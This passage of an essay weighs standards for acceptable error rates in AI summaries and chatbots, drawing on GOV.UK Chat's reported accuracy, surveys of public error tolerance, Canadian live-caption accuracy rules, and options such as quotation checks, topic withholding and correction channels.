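GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers questions from official British guidance, falls between the two. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) puts its accuracy at 90% and reports that it beats widely used AI assistants on questions about government. The assessors call an answer accurate only if it meets all the standards of the published guidance, so the guidance itself would score 100%. But the guidance is of little use to someone who can't find the right page or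 understand it. Some users told the researchers that the chatbot had saved them a phone call.

This standard requires knowing what each reader would otherwise have read, which nobody does, and an average can hide readers who are worse off. Suppose 60% of readers would have opened a page with a 2% chance of an error and 40% would have opened one with a 10% chance. The average is 5.2%, so a summary that is wrong 4% of the time meets the standard while doubling the risk for most readers. The alternatives may also get worse over time if publishers lose the visits that pay for their reporting.

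Researchers could test the standard directly by hiding AI Overviews from a random group of people, as Agarwal and Sen did, and then quizzing everyone in the study on what they had searched for. Agarwal and Sen instead asked people how satisfied they were, which is easier to measure but doesn't show who ended up believing something false.

### Limits by severity and topic

A wrong repair bill for a swimming pool shouldn't count as much as wrong advice about a drug. *AI Mismatches* (2025), a guide to spotting potential harm before building an AI product, recommends judging how severe an error would be and how easily users could detect it. Developers need a comprehensive plan to reduce the risk if errors are severe and hard to detect, but may not need to do anything if errors are mild and obvious. Severity and detectability are the last two terms of the model above, and developers can use them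 to focus effort where it prevents the most harm.

An average across topics can hide the errors that this approach is meant to find. *New GOV.UK chatbot*, by LITRG, a British group that works on tax for people with low incomes, describes a small test in which GOV.UK Chat seemed less accurate on tax than its overall accuracy of 90%. In one case, the first line of the answer could be mistaken for a complete reply, but later lines told the user to check whether their income was over a threshold. The group was concerned that some people would stop reading after the first line.

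Such limits are much easier to set than to enforce. Severity depends on the reader as well as the topic, since advice to eat less fat is fine for many people but dangerous for a few. Severe errors are also rare, so verifying a low limit takes a large sample. To be 95% confident that fewer than one summary in 10,000 contains a severe error, an auditor would have to find none in about 30,000 randomly chosen summaries, roughly ten times as many as the EBU's journalists reviewed.

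### No false statement under a named source

A company that attributes a sentence to a broadcaster is using the broadcaster's reputation, and some readers will blame the broadcaster for any mistake in the sentence. This is a good argument for tolerating no false attributions, whatever the limit for other errors. The EBU and BBC ask for something close to this in the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit*. They include "All facts presented by the assistant are accurate" in their description of a good answer, and they want quotations to match the cited source exactly.

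A company could prevent most quotation errors cheaply. Software can search the source for the quoted words and hold back the sentence if they aren't there. This check would have caught the altered Sharon Graham quotation, but not the summary that attributes "a panic over nothing" to the engineer in Aldbrook, because those words are in the article and only the speaker is wrong.

Newspapers don't meet this standard either. In the surveys that Porlezza and colleagues report, the people quoted complained of misquotation in 21% of American stories and 26.5% of Swiss ones. But unlike an AI company, a newspaper that misquotes someone puts its own name at risk rather than somebody else's.

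The bigger problem is that the rule protects publishers well but readers only partly, because a company could comply by leaving out the names. "Aldbrook council has closed the pool in a panic over nothing" is just as misleading without "according to the local paper", and it gives the reader one less clue about where to check it.

A company could combine these standards by first asking whether a summary improves on what the reader would otherwise see, then concentrating its checks on severe errors, and verifying quotations in every summary because that takes little work. The human error rate would mainly show that zero errors is an unrealistic target.

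### Which errors people accept

Another option is to ask the public what error rate they would accept. No study seems to have done this for AI summaries, but several have for other uses of AI.

Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021), in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, surveyed 3,086 people in Germany about software that predicts loan defaults, reoffending, job suitability and health behaviour. Respondents expected roughly one decision in four to be wrong, but would accept only an error rate 14 to 21 percentage points lower than that. They were not consistently stricter with algorithms than with human experts. People who had been unemployed in the past ten years were more willing to accept an algorithm passing an unsuitable job applicant.

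Staff at a Danish radiology department tolerated fewer errors from AI than from colleagues. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* reports an informal poll at a morning conference in 2022, in which 44 of them accepted an average error rate of 6.8% from AI and 11.3% from colleagues in reports on knee osteoarthritis. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, patients cared much more about the error rate and a second check than about whether a person or an AI made the decision, and they hardly minded whether the second checker was human.

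People also want more accuracy when more depends on it. In *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (Besanson and Todeschini, 2026), 24.1% of 170 respondents called accuracy "extremely important" in AI tools for work, compared with 8.8% for personal life. Those figures seem low, but the survey dates from September 2024 and let respondents decide what "accurate" meant. Someone looking up a symptom at home may also have far more at stake than someone drafting a memo at work.

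The type of error affects how people react to it. Participants in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) were more willing to use a chatbot again after a factual mistake than after a hallucination or a biased answer. Experiments cited in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) found that people lowered their estimate of a system's accuracy more when it failed at something easy. Even understandable failures lower people's ratings considerably. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), people rated software at about 95 when it detected everyone near the track and about 70 when it missed people who were barely visible.

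These results can help a company predict which errors will annoy its users, but they are a bad basis for deciding how many errors to allow, because people in such studies usually know about the error. In ordinary use, an absurd mistake about the pope makes users trust a service somewhat less, while a missing condition on the pool's reopening has no such effect because nobody notices it. A company that fixed only the errors its users wouldn't tolerate might fix the obvious ones and leave the rest. A good reputation can also make users less alert to errors. Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that some users dismissed the risk of inaccurate answers because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

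### Official limits

No regulator, standards body or company seems to have published a maximum error rate for AI summaries. The closest official number applies to live television captions, which also reword what someone else said.

Canada's broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, used to require live English-language captions to match 95% of the spoken words. Every difference counted as an error, even when a captioner had sensibly shortened a rapid exchange. In 2014, broadcasters reported that none of them met the target. The regulator later suspended it, and CRTC's *English-language closed captioning mandatory quality standards relating to the accuracy rate* (2019) replaced it with a score of at least 98, binding since March 2020:

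> score = (captioned words − deductions for errors) ÷ captioned words × 100

The deduction depends on the type of error, so it is smaller for a harmless paraphrase than for a misleading caption. In a ten-minute sample of 1,500 words, the deductions could add up to 30. Broadcasters must score two programmes a month and publish the results each year. They must use certified evaluators, because people with only three hours of training had produced inconsistent scores. But the broadcasters pick the programmes, and one captioning company objected that they could pick their best.

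The acceptable number of errors depends on the task. CRTC's *TV Access for People who are Deaf or Hard of Hearing* gives an accuracy target of 100% for pre-recorded programmes and 85% for live French captions. In May 2026, the CRTC set captioning rules for streaming services (CRTC, 2026). According to the legal news site Mondaq, these rules require 100% accuracy for new pre-recorded programmes but set no fixed standard for live ones.

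A regulator could copy much of this for AI summaries, including the deductions by type of error and the regular samples. Scoring would be harder, because an evaluator can check captions against a full transcript, while a summary is supposed to leave out most of its source. The Canadian experience also suggests that a strict limit can achieve little if nobody can meet it.

Companies and public bodies publish the accuracy they have achieved more readily than the minimum they would accept. Bloomberg's 99% described how its summaries had performed, not a level below which it would withdraw them. In 2024 the Government Digital Service judged that the first version of GOV.UK Chat fell short of the accuracy a government site needs, without giving a number. By March 2026 accuracy had risen from an early benchmark of 76% to 90%, and the team felt confident enough to open the service to everyone who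 used the GOV.UK app. It didn't explain why 90% was enough.

*AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the app had 563,000 registered users at the launch in May. If each asked one question that the chatbot answered, a 10% failure rate would produce about 56,000 inaccurate answers. That number overstates the danger, since the team says the fault is often an answer that covers only part of the question. Outsiders can't tell how much it overstates the danger without a figure for harmful errors.

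### What a company can do without a limit

A company can withhold summaries on sensitive topics. If 2% of the summaries in the model concerned medicines and diagnoses, and these contained half of the harmful errors, withholding them would cut those errors from 4,500 to 2,250 a day. It would also take away 200,000 summaries a day, most of them correct, from people who may have no better source.

Google's removal of AI Overviews from some medical searches shows how hard it is to decide which searches should get a summary. Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* reports that reworded liver-test searches stopped producing Overviews within hours, but Google still offered to answer the same questions in AI Mode. GOV.UK Chat's developers rejected fixes for individual questions because the service covers hundreds of thousands of pages.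 Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that a model sorts questions by type before answering, and separate checks screen both the question and the answer. The team prefers a partial answer, or none, to a misleading one.

Showing the source's own words rules out invented facts. The last sentence of the Aldbrook article is barely longer than a summary of it and keeps the condition about the £600,000. An extract can still mislead by omission. Pettifer's remark would be just as one-sided if the extract left out the cracked beams. Extracts also don't help someone who needs several pages combined or a technical text simplified.

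Published error rates would help readers decide when to check a summary against the original, but only if the rates came from a random sample, were broken down by topic and separated harmful errors from trivial ones. A single flattering average might do more harm than good if it persuaded people to stop checking.

A correction channel helps only if somebody acts on the reports, and newspapers have a poor record of doing so. In Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*, Maier describes tracking 1,220 stories in which the people quoted had found factual errors. The newspapers corrected 23 of them. Only about one in ten of those who found an error had told the newspaper, and 130 complaints led to four corrections. If the same share of harmful errors in the model were corrected, about 2%, then about 4,900 of the 5,000 each day would remain uncorrected.

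Newsrooms can correct more of their errors when they try. Maier reports that after National Public Radio adopted a stricter policy in 2008, it posted nearly as many corrections in one month as in the previous two years. AI companies would probably find readers willing to help, since Kelley and colleagues' respondents liked being invited to give feedback much more than being warned about mistakes. Unlike a printed newspaper, an AI company could also send the correction to signed-in users who had seen the faulty summary.

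Canada's caption rules require a broadcaster that repeats a live programme to correct the captions first, if it has had enough time. An AI company could accept a similar duty not to repeat an error that someone has already reported. Because the wording of its summaries keeps changing, it would have to check new ones for the false claim rather than just delete the old text.
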